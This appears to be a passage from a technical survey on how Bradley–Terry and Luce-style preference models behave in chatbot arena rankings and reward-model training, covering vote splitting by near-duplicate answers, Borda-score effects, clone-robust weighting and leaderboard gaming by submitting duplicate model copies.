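The Bradley–Terry model also implies a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate over C must be at least as high as both A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* finds violations in all seven sets. In one violation, A is Llama 4 Maverick, B is DeepSeek R1 and C is DeepSeek V3. Unusually decisive votes between the two DeepSeek models could explain it, but so could sampling error. In every set, one model still beat all the others, so the violations do not cast doubt on which model came first.

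### Why attention predicts the opposite effect

Xing attributes broken odds to people's limited attention instead. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote equal the true difference in quality times an attention multiplier, plus a default that covers habits such as preferring the first answer. The multiplier is small when the difference is hard to notice. A 50–50 split may therefore mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw most people miss.

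This formula is the same as the one for decisiveness except for the default, but the two accounts differ in which pairs should have a large multiplier. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, limited attention should make votes between them less decisive than votes between unrelated models, with a multiplier below 1. Bakshi and colleagues report the opposite. Dropping ties cannot explain this result, because the multipliers stayed above 1 when ties counted as half wins.

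Shared wording may make the remaining differences easier to spot, just as an extra dollar is easy to spot when both trips go to Paris. If so, the attention account would fit a multiplier above or below 1 unless someone measured attention separately.

Response times could provide such a measurement. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people on which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when their distances from the target differed most. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of that difference. If an arena recorded how long visitors took to vote, it might find that even splits have different causes when the votes are slow than when they are quick, although reading two long answers is a very different task from comparing bars.

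### What the failure costs

In principle, Bradley–Terry scores can put models in the wrong order when the pairwise odds don't multiply as the model assumes. Xing gives an example in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better model wins most of the votes in every pair. A beats B in 60% of votes and C in 60%, while B beats C in 88%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry scores put B first and imply that A would beat B only 47% of the time.

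The changes on the arena leaderboard are much smaller. When Bakshi and colleagues added multipliers for related models to the 2024 scores, the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999. The average model moved by 2.2 Elo points, the largest move was 8, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the order.

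The predicted odds between related models are less reliable. On 2024 votes held out of the fit, the true log-odds between relatives were about 9% larger than plain scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 62% should have been about 63%, and one of 70% about 72%. This average error is smaller than readers might expect from the multiplier of 1.37, partly because most related pairs share only a lab. The error can be larger for individual pairs. For example, plain scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance against yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

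A lab needs these odds to tell whether people prefer its new version to the old one. Plain scores tend to understate how much better or worse the new version is.

### Correcting the scores or collecting direct votes

One remedy is to keep the multipliers in the scoring model. Bakshi and colleagues tried a correction with six extra parameters: each kind of related pair had one for decisiveness and one for ties. It reduced the prediction error on held-out 2024 votes by about 0.1%, nearly all of it from predicting ties better. The decisiveness parameters alone reduced the error in the log-odds between related models from 9% to 4%.

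*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses a more flexible method that learns from the votes which models perform alike. In the same comparisons, its overall gain was at most about a fifth as large, and it did worse than plain scores on unseen pairs. Specifying in advance which pairs are related seems to matter more than adding parameters.

A correction learned from old models may not work on new ones. To test this, the researchers learned the multipliers from the 2024 votes and froze them. They scored the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models, then predicted the votes between related ones. The multipliers improved the predicted win rates only slightly, and the interval for the improvement included zero. In this test and three similar ones on new 2024 releases, the frozen multipliers overcorrected, so the true log-odds were only 88 to 95% of the corrected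 ones. A correction based on similar wording and formatting did better. It removed an 11% error in the 2025 log-odds, but its gain in predicting winners was also too uncertain to establish. The researchers had specified the test before running it, but they had already analysed the votes it used.

Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem, because a win rate measured from those votes does not depend on the product rule. Bakshi and colleagues simulated how accurately a lab could estimate the win rate of a new model version or size against an older one.

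| Decisive votes | Votes against other models, plain scores | Votes against other models, correct multiplier | Direct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 6.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The entries are typical errors in percentage points. With plain scores, the error never falls much below 2.5 points, however many votes the lab collects, because those scores are biased. About 260 direct votes, not counting ties, bring the error down to 3 points. If 44% of votes are ties, the lab needs about 460 votes in total. The simulation assumes the 2024 multipliers are right, so it isn't further evidence for them, but the case for direct votes doesn't depend on their exact values.

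Direct votes between two models, however, only measure how those two compare with each other. The 64.7% win rate of Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B is the right figure for someone choosing between them. But converting it to a gap of 105 Elo points would exaggerate how much better the larger model does against other models. The gap of 73 points is a better guide to that.

### Why the votes cannot show the cause

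Similarity can explain decisive votes between related models, but so can differences among voters. Suppose a lab releases two versions of a model, and every voter prefers the new one to the old one at odds of 2 to 1. Half the voters like the lab's style and half dislike it. Everyone follows the Luce formula, and a model from another lab has a strength of 1.

| Voters | Strength of old version | Strength of new version | Old beats the outsider | New beats the outsider | New beats old |
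|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the style | 4 | 8 | 80% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Dislike the style | 0.25 | 0.5 | 20% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone | – | – | 50% | 61.1% | 66.7% |

The pooled votes against the outsider imply that the new version should beat the old one 61.1% of the time, but it wins 66.7% of the time. The multiplier is about 1.5, even though no voter finds near-copies easier to compare. This happens because disagreement about style pulls the votes against the outsider towards 50–50 but doesn't affect votes between two models that share the style.

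Two groups of prompts give the same numbers as two groups of voters. If both versions are strong at coding and weak at poetry, pooling the prompts makes their votes look unusually decisive. The topic analysis counts against a simple form of this explanation, but Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out finer differences among prompts. The smaller shift within prompts in their three-answer experiment suggests that pooling accounts for part of the pattern.

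Very different populations can produce the same pairwise results, no matter how many votes are collected. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equal groups each have a different ranking. In both populations, each model beats every later one in exactly 60% of votes. Yet if users try only the top three models, a, b and c, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, while 40% of the first population see only the three they like least.

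Choices among three answers would reveal more than pairwise votes. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which each option's value to a randomly chosen person follows a normal distribution, and the values of different options may be correlated. They prove that choices from sets of three determine the correlations, but pairwise votes cannot. For instance, if all the options have the same average value, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. But a correlation found from choices among three could come from stable differences among people or from how each person compares similar answers.

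Separating those causes requires repeated votes. An analyst could compare odds within a single prompt if many visitors judged the same two answers, and within a single person if the same visitors judged many pairs. But arena visitors write their own prompts, and usually nobody else votes on the resulting answers, so the public votes allow only coarse versions of these comparisons.

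## Training reward models on two answers or on longer lists

Arena visitors compare two answers at a time, but the annotators who produce training data for reward models sometimes see four or more. The number matters because the usual training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, contains the Luce formula. When a list includes several similar answers, this loss can make the reward model give higher scores to the kind of answer that fewer people like.

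### The softmax in the training loss

Suppose an annotator sees an option set Y of answers to a prompt x and chooses y. The loss for this choice is

−ln [ e^r(x, y) / (the sum of e^r(x, y′) over all answers y′ in Y) ],

where r is the reward model's score. The fraction is the Luce share of the chosen answer, with e^r as its strength. Developers add up the loss over all choices and adjust the reward model to reduce the total. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With more, the difference between two answers' scores has to explain the odds between them in every list that contains both.

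Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this loss on people's choices of the best of four continuations or summaries. They offered four because an annotator who has already read the prompt can compare extra answers with little added effort. A single model often wrote all four, so similar answers were common.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by treating the random noise in Thurstone's theory as each annotator's personal bias towards an answer. It assumes that these biases are independent. That is doubtful for near-copies, because an annotator who is unusually fond of one short answer will probably like another short answer too.

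Such a problem is rarely visible in reward data. Sun and colleagues note that a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so the comparisons form no loops on which to test the product rule.

### How direct preference optimization inherits the assumption

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of reward training, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model π₀. The best model under this goal is

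π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the softmax. DPO substitutes the rest of the expression into the loss above. An answer's strength is now the ratio π/π₀ raised to the power β, but the odds between two answers still can't depend on the rest of the list. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO and reward training lead to the same best model whenever the reward loss has a minimum.

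### How the majority's favourite loses

In 2023, Xu and colleagues gave the first full statement of the problem for language models. In their example, 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. Annotators see two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. Each picks at random among the answers they like, so the choices split 30/30/40.

Three scores can reproduce these shares exactly, which minimizes the loss. The minority's answer then gets a reward that is ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than either of the others. If annotators had seen only one answer of each kind, they would have split 60/40, and the majority's answer would have scored ln(3/2), or about 0.41, higher. The log-odds shift is 0.69, as in the red bus example, and here it is large enough to reverse the order.

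Real lists vary in composition. Let p be the share of people in the majority, q the share of sampled answers that are of the majority's kind, and n the number of answers in each list. Xu and colleagues prove that with three or more answers, training favours the minority's kind if p is below

F(q) = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ).

F is the average share of answers of the majority's kind in lists that contain both kinds. If the two kinds had equal rewards, the softmax would predict that annotators choose the majority's kind with frequency F. When they choose it less often, the fit gives it a lower reward than the other kind. Lists with only one kind of answer don't affect the gap between the two rewards.

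| Answers per list | F when 80% of samples are of the majority's kind | Fitted rewards if 60% of people are in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Majority's kind ahead by 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.66 | Minority's kind ahead by 0.30 |

With nine answers, F is 0.77, so even a 75% majority would lose. But F is always 0.5 if the model writes both kinds equally often. With lists of four, a 60% majority keeps its lead as long as the kind it prefers makes up less than about 68% of the samples. The error therefore favours whichever kind is rarer in the lists, so a model that already writes mostly what people like produces training data that push it away from doing so. If developers keep collecting lists from the improved model, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries, the problem could return after each round of training.

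Xu and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, the trained model almost stops writing the majority's kind of answer. This result depends on their version of the training goal, in which the reward counts for more as the dataset gets larger. A fixed penalty limits the effect, but in the four-answer case, a β of 0.1 would still reduce the majority's kind from 80% of the model's answers to about 17%.

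### Four answers about Oppenheimer

Xu and colleagues then trained a real reward model based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, while GPT-4 added some background.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each choice, the researchers had a 70% chance of telling it to look for an informative answer and otherwise told it to look for a concise one. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, both from pairs and from lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The researchers trained one set of reward models on 800 pairs and another on 800 lists of four, then tested both sets on 1,000 new pairs.

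The reward models trained on pairs predicted the annotators' choices about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible when annotators disagree this much. Those trained on lists of four were right less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. This happens because the softmax fits rewards to each answer's share of the choices. Three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the one GPT-3.5 answer got 30%, so the best-fitting reward is higher for GPT-3.5's answer by ln(9/7), or about 0.25.

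The experiment shows that a neural network can make the predicted error, but not how often it does so in practice. The researchers report results for only one prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results. The annotators were simulated, with two sharply different tastes, and every long list had the same three-to-one composition.

Ordinary lists may cause much smaller shifts. In the three-answer experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, adding an answer from a related model shifted the pooled log-odds by only 0.10. A shift of that size reverses the order only if the preferred answer would have won less than 52.5% of direct comparisons. Paraphrases or several similar answers in one list could have a larger effect.

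### People choosing robot paths

In an earlier robotics experiment, *LESS is More* (Bobu and colleagues, 2020) tested the same prediction with real people. It studied the Boltzmann model, which robots use to infer people's preferences from their actions. The model is the Luce formula with e^reward as each path's strength.

When people chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, 47.5% chose left. After the researchers added similar paths on the right, 41% chose left. The Boltzmann model predicted a fall to 23%, while the share would have stayed at 47.5% if the added paths had drawn choices only from the original path on the right. The added paths did draw some choices from the left, but far fewer than the Boltzmann model predicted.

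A robot that learned rewards from the larger set using the Boltzmann model would overestimate the odds of the left path over a typical path on the right by a factor of about 2.3. In this experiment, as in Xu's, the option with fewer near-copies is rated too highly.

Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, divides each path's strength by its total similarity to all the paths in the set, including itself:

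P(A, S) = [e^r(A) / s(A, S)] / (the sum of e^r(B) / s(B, S) over all paths B in S),

where s(A, S) is that total. If one path on the left and two identical paths on the right all have the same reward, the left path has a total similarity of 1 and the others have 2 each. Their adjusted strengths are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the left path keeps half the choices. The result depends on how the designers measure similarity. In this experiment, LESS predicted that the left path's share would stay at 47.5%, which was 6.5 points too high but much closer than the Boltzmann prediction.

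### Two methods that fail even with pairs

With reward training and DPO, the failure Xu and colleagues describe can occur only when annotators see lists of at least three answers. Two other methods can fail even when annotators see only pairs, because these methods treat the language model's own probabilities as the answers' strengths.

*Inclusive learning* aims to make a model's answers reflect the range of people's tastes. If 60% of people like one kind of answer, about 60% of the model's answers should be of that kind. The method fits the Luce formula to annotators' choices, with the model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's strength.

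If the majority's answers win 60% of pairs, the fit makes each of them 1.5 times as probable as each of the minority's answers. If there are 10 ways to write the majority's kind of answer and m ways to write the minority's, then with plenty of data the majority's kind makes up 15/(15 + m) of the model's output. That share is the intended 60% when m is 10, but only 13% when m is 100 and 1.5% when m is 1,000.

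The pairwise choices are sound and fit the Luce formula exactly. The method then extends the formula to everything the model could write, a vast set in which every rewording counts as a separate option.

*Sequence likelihood calibration*, or SLiC, trains the model to make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. Xu and colleagues prove that SLiC has the same flaw. They expect both methods to favour long answers because these can be reworded in far more ways than short ones, but they did not test this on real language models.

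DPO avoids this problem with pairs because it measures an answer's probability relative to the original model. If the original model spreads its probability over a hundred rewordings, each one starts with a small share. DPO multiplies each share by the same factor, so the number of rewordings has no further effect.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can also collect ranked lists of answers and train the reward model on pairs from each list. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The developers trained on every possible pair from each ranking, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

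When the developers shuffled all these pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several closely related pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the averaging also stops prompts with longer lists from dominating training.

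Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting lists into pairs might be more robust but warn that it may have other flaws. Their 60/40 example shows that the benefit depends on what the annotators record. Suppose each annotator ranks the answers they like above the rest and orders equally good answers at random.

| Data from the annotators | Training method | Fitted odds of a majority-kind answer over the minority's |
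|---|---|---|
| Choice from a pair | Bradley–Terry | 1.5 |
| Best of three | Softmax over the list | 0.75 |
| Best of three | Split into pairs, with the best beating each of the others | 0.75 |
| Full ranking of three | Split into all pairs | 1.5 |
| Full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 2 |

Splitting lists into pairs doesn't help if annotators record only the best answer. The minority's answer is best in 40% of lists and each majority-kind answer in 30%, so the pairs have the same 4-to-3 odds as the softmax. A full ranking also records that when one majority-kind answer is best, the other comes second. Each then ranks above the minority's answer in 60% of lists, and splitting recovers the correct odds.

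The *Plackett–Luce model* in the last row treats a ranking as a series of separate choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. For a ranking of A, B, C, it multiplies two Luce shares:

v(A)/(v(A) + v(B) + v(C)) × v(B)/(v(B) + v(C)).

In the example, it overstates the majority's lead. After an annotator in the majority picks one of the two answers they like, they are certain to pick the other next. The model counts the second pick as new evidence for the kind of answer the majority prefers, although both picks come from the same taste.

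Splitting a ranking into pairs assumes that annotators would have judged each pair the same way if they had seen it alone. The example satisfies this assumption by design, but real annotators may not. Someone may rank A first partly because a damaged copy of A makes it look good, and then "A over B" enters the data as if the copy had not been there. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* also warns that such effects matter particularly when annotators rank several answers at once. The split data can't reveal the problem, because a single ranking never contains a cycle. Its 36 pairs look consistent even if the annotator would have judged some of them differently if shown each pair alone.

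Developers can test whether the other answers in a list affect how annotators compare two of them by showing a random sample of the pairs on their own to similar annotators. If A beats B about 60% of the time, detecting a log-odds shift of 0.30 takes roughly 730 independent judgments in each format. If the shift is small, developers could keep the ranking format, which costs less per pair.

### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

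Both pairs and lists are in current use. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models as pervasive in language model post-training.

Several recent methods use full rankings. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett–Luce reward model to rankings of answers, using features from a written rubric. In robotics, *HALO* (2025) fits the same kind of model to ranked navigation actions, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses an image-understanding model to rank several segments of a robot's behaviour. A robot's possible actions can differ by tiny amounts, so such lists seem likely to contain near-copies.

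*STAIF* (2026) uses one preferred answer and several rejected ones, and applies a softmax to the DPO scores of the whole list. Xu and colleagues' failure result is for this same loss. Whether it causes problems depends on how the developers choose the preferred answer and how similar the rejected ones are. People also produce best-of-list data in ordinary work, and Xu and colleagues mention customer-service agents who send one of several suggested replies.

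*ResponseRank* (2025) applies the Plackett–Luce model to lists of comparisons, ranked by how strongly the annotator seemed to prefer the winner of each. It uses faster responses as a sign of stronger preference. Luce independence then applies to the order of the comparisons, so two similar answers in one comparison do not split votes as they would in a list of answers.

The main arguments for using lists are speed and convenience. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that ranking five answers is faster than judging all ten pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls list-based reward models a natural fit for GRPO, a training method that already samples several answers to each prompt. Developers can get both advantages without the Plackett–Luce loss by splitting the rankings into pairs.

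Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Plackett–Luce model's predictions unchanged, as *Steered Not Stirred* points out, so lists, like pairs, don't determine a zero point for reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also claims that a reward model learns only differences in reward from pairs but learns the absolute scale from lists. The claim about lists is wrong for the Plackett–Luce model.

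### What pairwise training may still get wrong

Collecting only comparisons between two answers prevents vote splitting. However, a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the fitted rewards can still depend on which other answers are compared. Comparing near-copies may cause a separate problem. Arena votes between related models are more decisive than the models' scores imply. If the same is true of two answers from one model, a reward model would misjudge the gap between them.

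Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, most of them of Reddit posts. They estimated how decisive the judgments were for different kinds of pairs, adjusting for each summary's quality and each annotator's consistency. The decisiveness multiplier was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24) for two summaries from the same model, relative to a baseline of 1 for a human-written summary against a model's.

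The evidence for this result is weak. The multiplier was only 1.02 in the part of the data used to train reward models and 1.08 in the rest, and both intervals included 1. When models had written both summaries, judgments were less decisive for pairs that were closer in meaning, the opposite of the arena pattern. The estimation method was also imprecise. When the researchers simulated data with known multipliers, some errors were about half as large as the effect they were trying to measure. They call the test inconclusive.

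A multiplier of 1.17 would matter less than the vote splitting in long lists, because it wouldn't change which of two answers ranks higher. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several samples, but reward training and DPO also use the size of the gap between rewards. With a β of 0.1, a true reward gap of 0.30 should multiply the odds between two answers by about 20. If annotators' extra decisiveness inflated the gap to 0.35, the factor would be about 33.

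## How adding answers or models changes a fitted ranking

Asking annotators to compare two answers at a time stops similar answers from splitting votes, but other answers in the pool can still affect the fitted ranking. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. B beats R in 60% of comparisons, whether or not anyone sees G. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to comparisons of B and R puts B first. If developers add comparisons of G with B and R and fit the model again, R comes first.

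### The fit follows average win rates

The reversal follows from a theorem that Halpern and colleagues state for reward models. If each answer can take any score, and there are enough comparisons to measure every win rate exactly, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average win rate against the pool. The equation behind the theorem goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments.

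Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, with P(y, y) = 1/2. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so that scores r predict a win rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training minimises the average of

−P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

over pairs y and z drawn independently from the pool. The proof has three steps.

1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This means that the average of P(y, z) over z equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z. The first average is y's Borda score, and the second is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y.
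2. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every answer, and it always increases with t.
3. By the first step, y's Borda score is f(r(y)). One answer therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the example, averaging each answer's win rates against the other two gives these results.

| | Against B | Against R | Against G | Borda score | Fitted strength |
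|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1 |
| R | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.36 |
| G | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0.29 |

The fitted strengths imply that R beats B 58% of the time, but R actually wins only 40%. They also imply that R beats G 82% of the time instead of 100%. The two errors cancel, so R's average win rate is correct.

R comes first if G makes up more than 20% of the answers drawn for comparison, and B comes first if G makes up less. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the fit may not follow Borda scores unless every pair gets the same number of votes. If people compared B and R more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, B would be first again. An arena can bring its ranking closer to the Borda order by weighting votes to correct for showing some pairs more often.

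None of this can happen if the product rule holds for the whole pool, because one set of strengths then reproduces every win rate. Here, B usually beats R and R always beats G, so the rule implies that B always beats G, but B beats G only 60% of the time.

### Two independence conditions, two verdicts

Arrow's independence applies to a fixed list of options, so we test it by changing the votes instead of removing G. Suppose the 40% change their ranking from R, G, B to R, B, G. Every voter still ranks B and R in the same order as before, but B's Borda score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while R's stays at 0.7. B moves ahead of R, which violates Arrow's independence.

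The fitted model still satisfies Luce independence, as does any model with one fixed score per answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that reward training does not satisfy independence, although Xu and colleagues wrote that it does. The paper explains that Xu and colleagues meant the choices that a fitted model predicts, whereas its own claim is about the procedure that turns people's votes into scores.

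R's victory can be defended. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring answers with broad acceptance over answers with a narrow majority, and R is nobody's last choice, while B is the last choice of 40% of people. Critics reply that the rule rewards bland answers. Even a developer who wants a compromise has reason to object, because R wins only if G happens to be in the pool.

*Jackpot* tests the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using blue, red and green for B, R and G. It trains a reward model on 2,048 comparisons generated from a simulated population with the rankings above, then trains Gemma to maximise the reward when asked for its favourite colour. Gemma answers blue almost every time when the data includes only blue and red, but red almost every time when green is added.

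The switch was this complete partly because the training did not penalize departures from the original model. A moderate penalty would not have prevented the switch, because with a β of 0.1, the fitted gap between red and blue would still multiply the odds of answering red by about 21.

### Majority labels and restricted scores

Some developers record only which answer in each pair won the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. B wins both of its contests, so adding G no longer changes B's rank. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. Adding answers can still change the order if majorities form a cycle. For example, if B beats R, but R beats two new answers that both beat B, then R wins two contests and B wins only one.

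Collecting a single label for each pair has the same effect on the fit, because that label is then the majority. This may explain why Xiao and colleagues found that reward training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, a result cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). However, one label can easily differ from what most people would say.

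Real reward models are also less flexible than the theorem assumes, since one network has to score every answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The same feature weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. This cannot happen with unrestricted scores, because an answer that everyone prefers always has the higher Borda score.

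Checking a fitted ranking for these effects requires no new votes. One test is to leave out one answer at a time, refit the scores and see whether the remaining answers change order. Another is to double the weight of every comparison that involves one answer, which shows how adding an exact copy of that answer would affect the ranking.

### When a copy changes the winner

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example in which a copy changes the order of two other answers. Three groups of annotators follow the Luce formula with different strengths for answers a, b and c:

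- 40% of annotators give them strengths of 100, 10 and 1.
- 30% give them 10, 1 and 100.
- 30% give them 1, 100 and 10.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda score | Borda score after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 64% | 45% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| b | 36% | – | 64% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| c | 55% | 36% | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Answer a wins least often against c, while b wins most often against c. Adding a copy of c doubles the number of comparisons with c, so b overtakes a. Someone could promote an answer in the same way by adding rewordings of the answers it beats.

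Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-learning method *robust to approximate clones* if adding near-copies of existing answers has little effect on the rewards. More precisely, for any pool and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing answer's reward by more than δ and gives the new answer a reward within δ of the original's. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population. It is stricter than the corresponding condition in voting theory, which concerns only the winner.

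Standard fitting fails this test even for exact copies, as the example shows. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models rarely repeat an answer word for word. They often write the same content in slightly different words, and there is no natural threshold for counting two such answers as copies.

### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

The researchers' remedy is to give each answer y a weight w(y), the share of all possible answers that are closer to y than to any other answer in the pool. Training then minimises

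−(the sum over pairs of w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))) + (λ/2) · (the sum of w(y) · r(y)²),

where λ sets a penalty that keeps the rewards finite.

Suppose all possible answers fill a unit square, and the pool contains answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer, at (0.9, 1), gives the near-copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy takes most of the original's weight, and together they have 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone.

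This method ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which answers with larger weights count for more as opponents. If a, b and c start with equal weights and an exact copy of c is added, c and the copy share c's original weight of one third, and a stays in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards change gradually with the distance between answers.

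The remedy works only for near-copies. In the first example, G resembles neither B nor R, so adding G would still put R first if its weight were above 20%.

### Descriptions of Paris

To test the method on text, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. They also used the model to simulate three types of annotators, with the same proportions and pattern of preferences as in the example above. For instance, 40% of the annotators really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food.

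Both datasets had 1,000 comparisons. The first contained descriptions on the three topics, and the second added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of those about food. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With weighted training, each topic's average reward was about the same on both datasets.

The standard method made the error the theory predicts, but the researchers had chosen preferences that would produce it. They used one prompt and simulated annotators, and they say the test does not show how common the problem is. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, whereas the proof assumes accurate win rates for every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single option, which would give each option more comparisons.

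The method also relies on a measure of distance between answers. The researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treated the set of possible answers as a cube in the embedding space. Other choices of this set gave similar results. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to such choices. The developer has to specify when two answers count as close, instead of finding duplicates.

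That can be hard to get right. Two solutions to 17 × 24 that differ only in the final digits may have very similar embeddings, although annotators strongly prefer the correct one. Rewards then don't change gradually with distance, so the proof doesn't apply. A bizarre answer with no others nearby might instead receive a large weight and influence the ranking more than several sensible answers.

### Identical models with different scores

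Copies would cause a separate problem for Arena rankings even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena in March 2025 without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The 17-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. A gap of that size corresponds to a win rate of only 52.4%. But a lab that published only the better score would have gained several places by luck. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops the Aya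 models and competes on the arena.

The order of neighbouring models can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both removed votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model.

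Hays and colleagues analyse what a lab gains by submitting copies when every visitor votes according to the same Bradley–Terry scores. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, so the lab has another chance of an unusually good result. They call this the *lottery ticket effect*, and it always helps the lab. Adding a copy also changes every model's fitted score, because the other models tend to lose to a strong copy and beat a weak one. This *new competitor effect* can help or hurt the lab, and it shrinks as the numbers of votes and models grow.

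The researchers prove that, with enough votes and models, the lottery ticket effect is the larger one whenever a model has a real chance of winning a leaderboard that its lab might otherwise lose. For example, if ten labs each submit one equally good model, each lab has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them instead submits five copies of its model, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

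The researchers estimated the gains on a real arena by simulating new votes, treating the published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. Submitting one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The best and worst models also gained little, because fewer models had scores close to theirs.

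Private testing offers a similar opportunity. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and recommend that arenas publish every variant's score and limit the number of variants. Hays and colleagues note that labs gain no advantage from luck in private tests if the arena discards the test votes and scores the released model on new ones. Labs can still use the tests to find out which variant is better.

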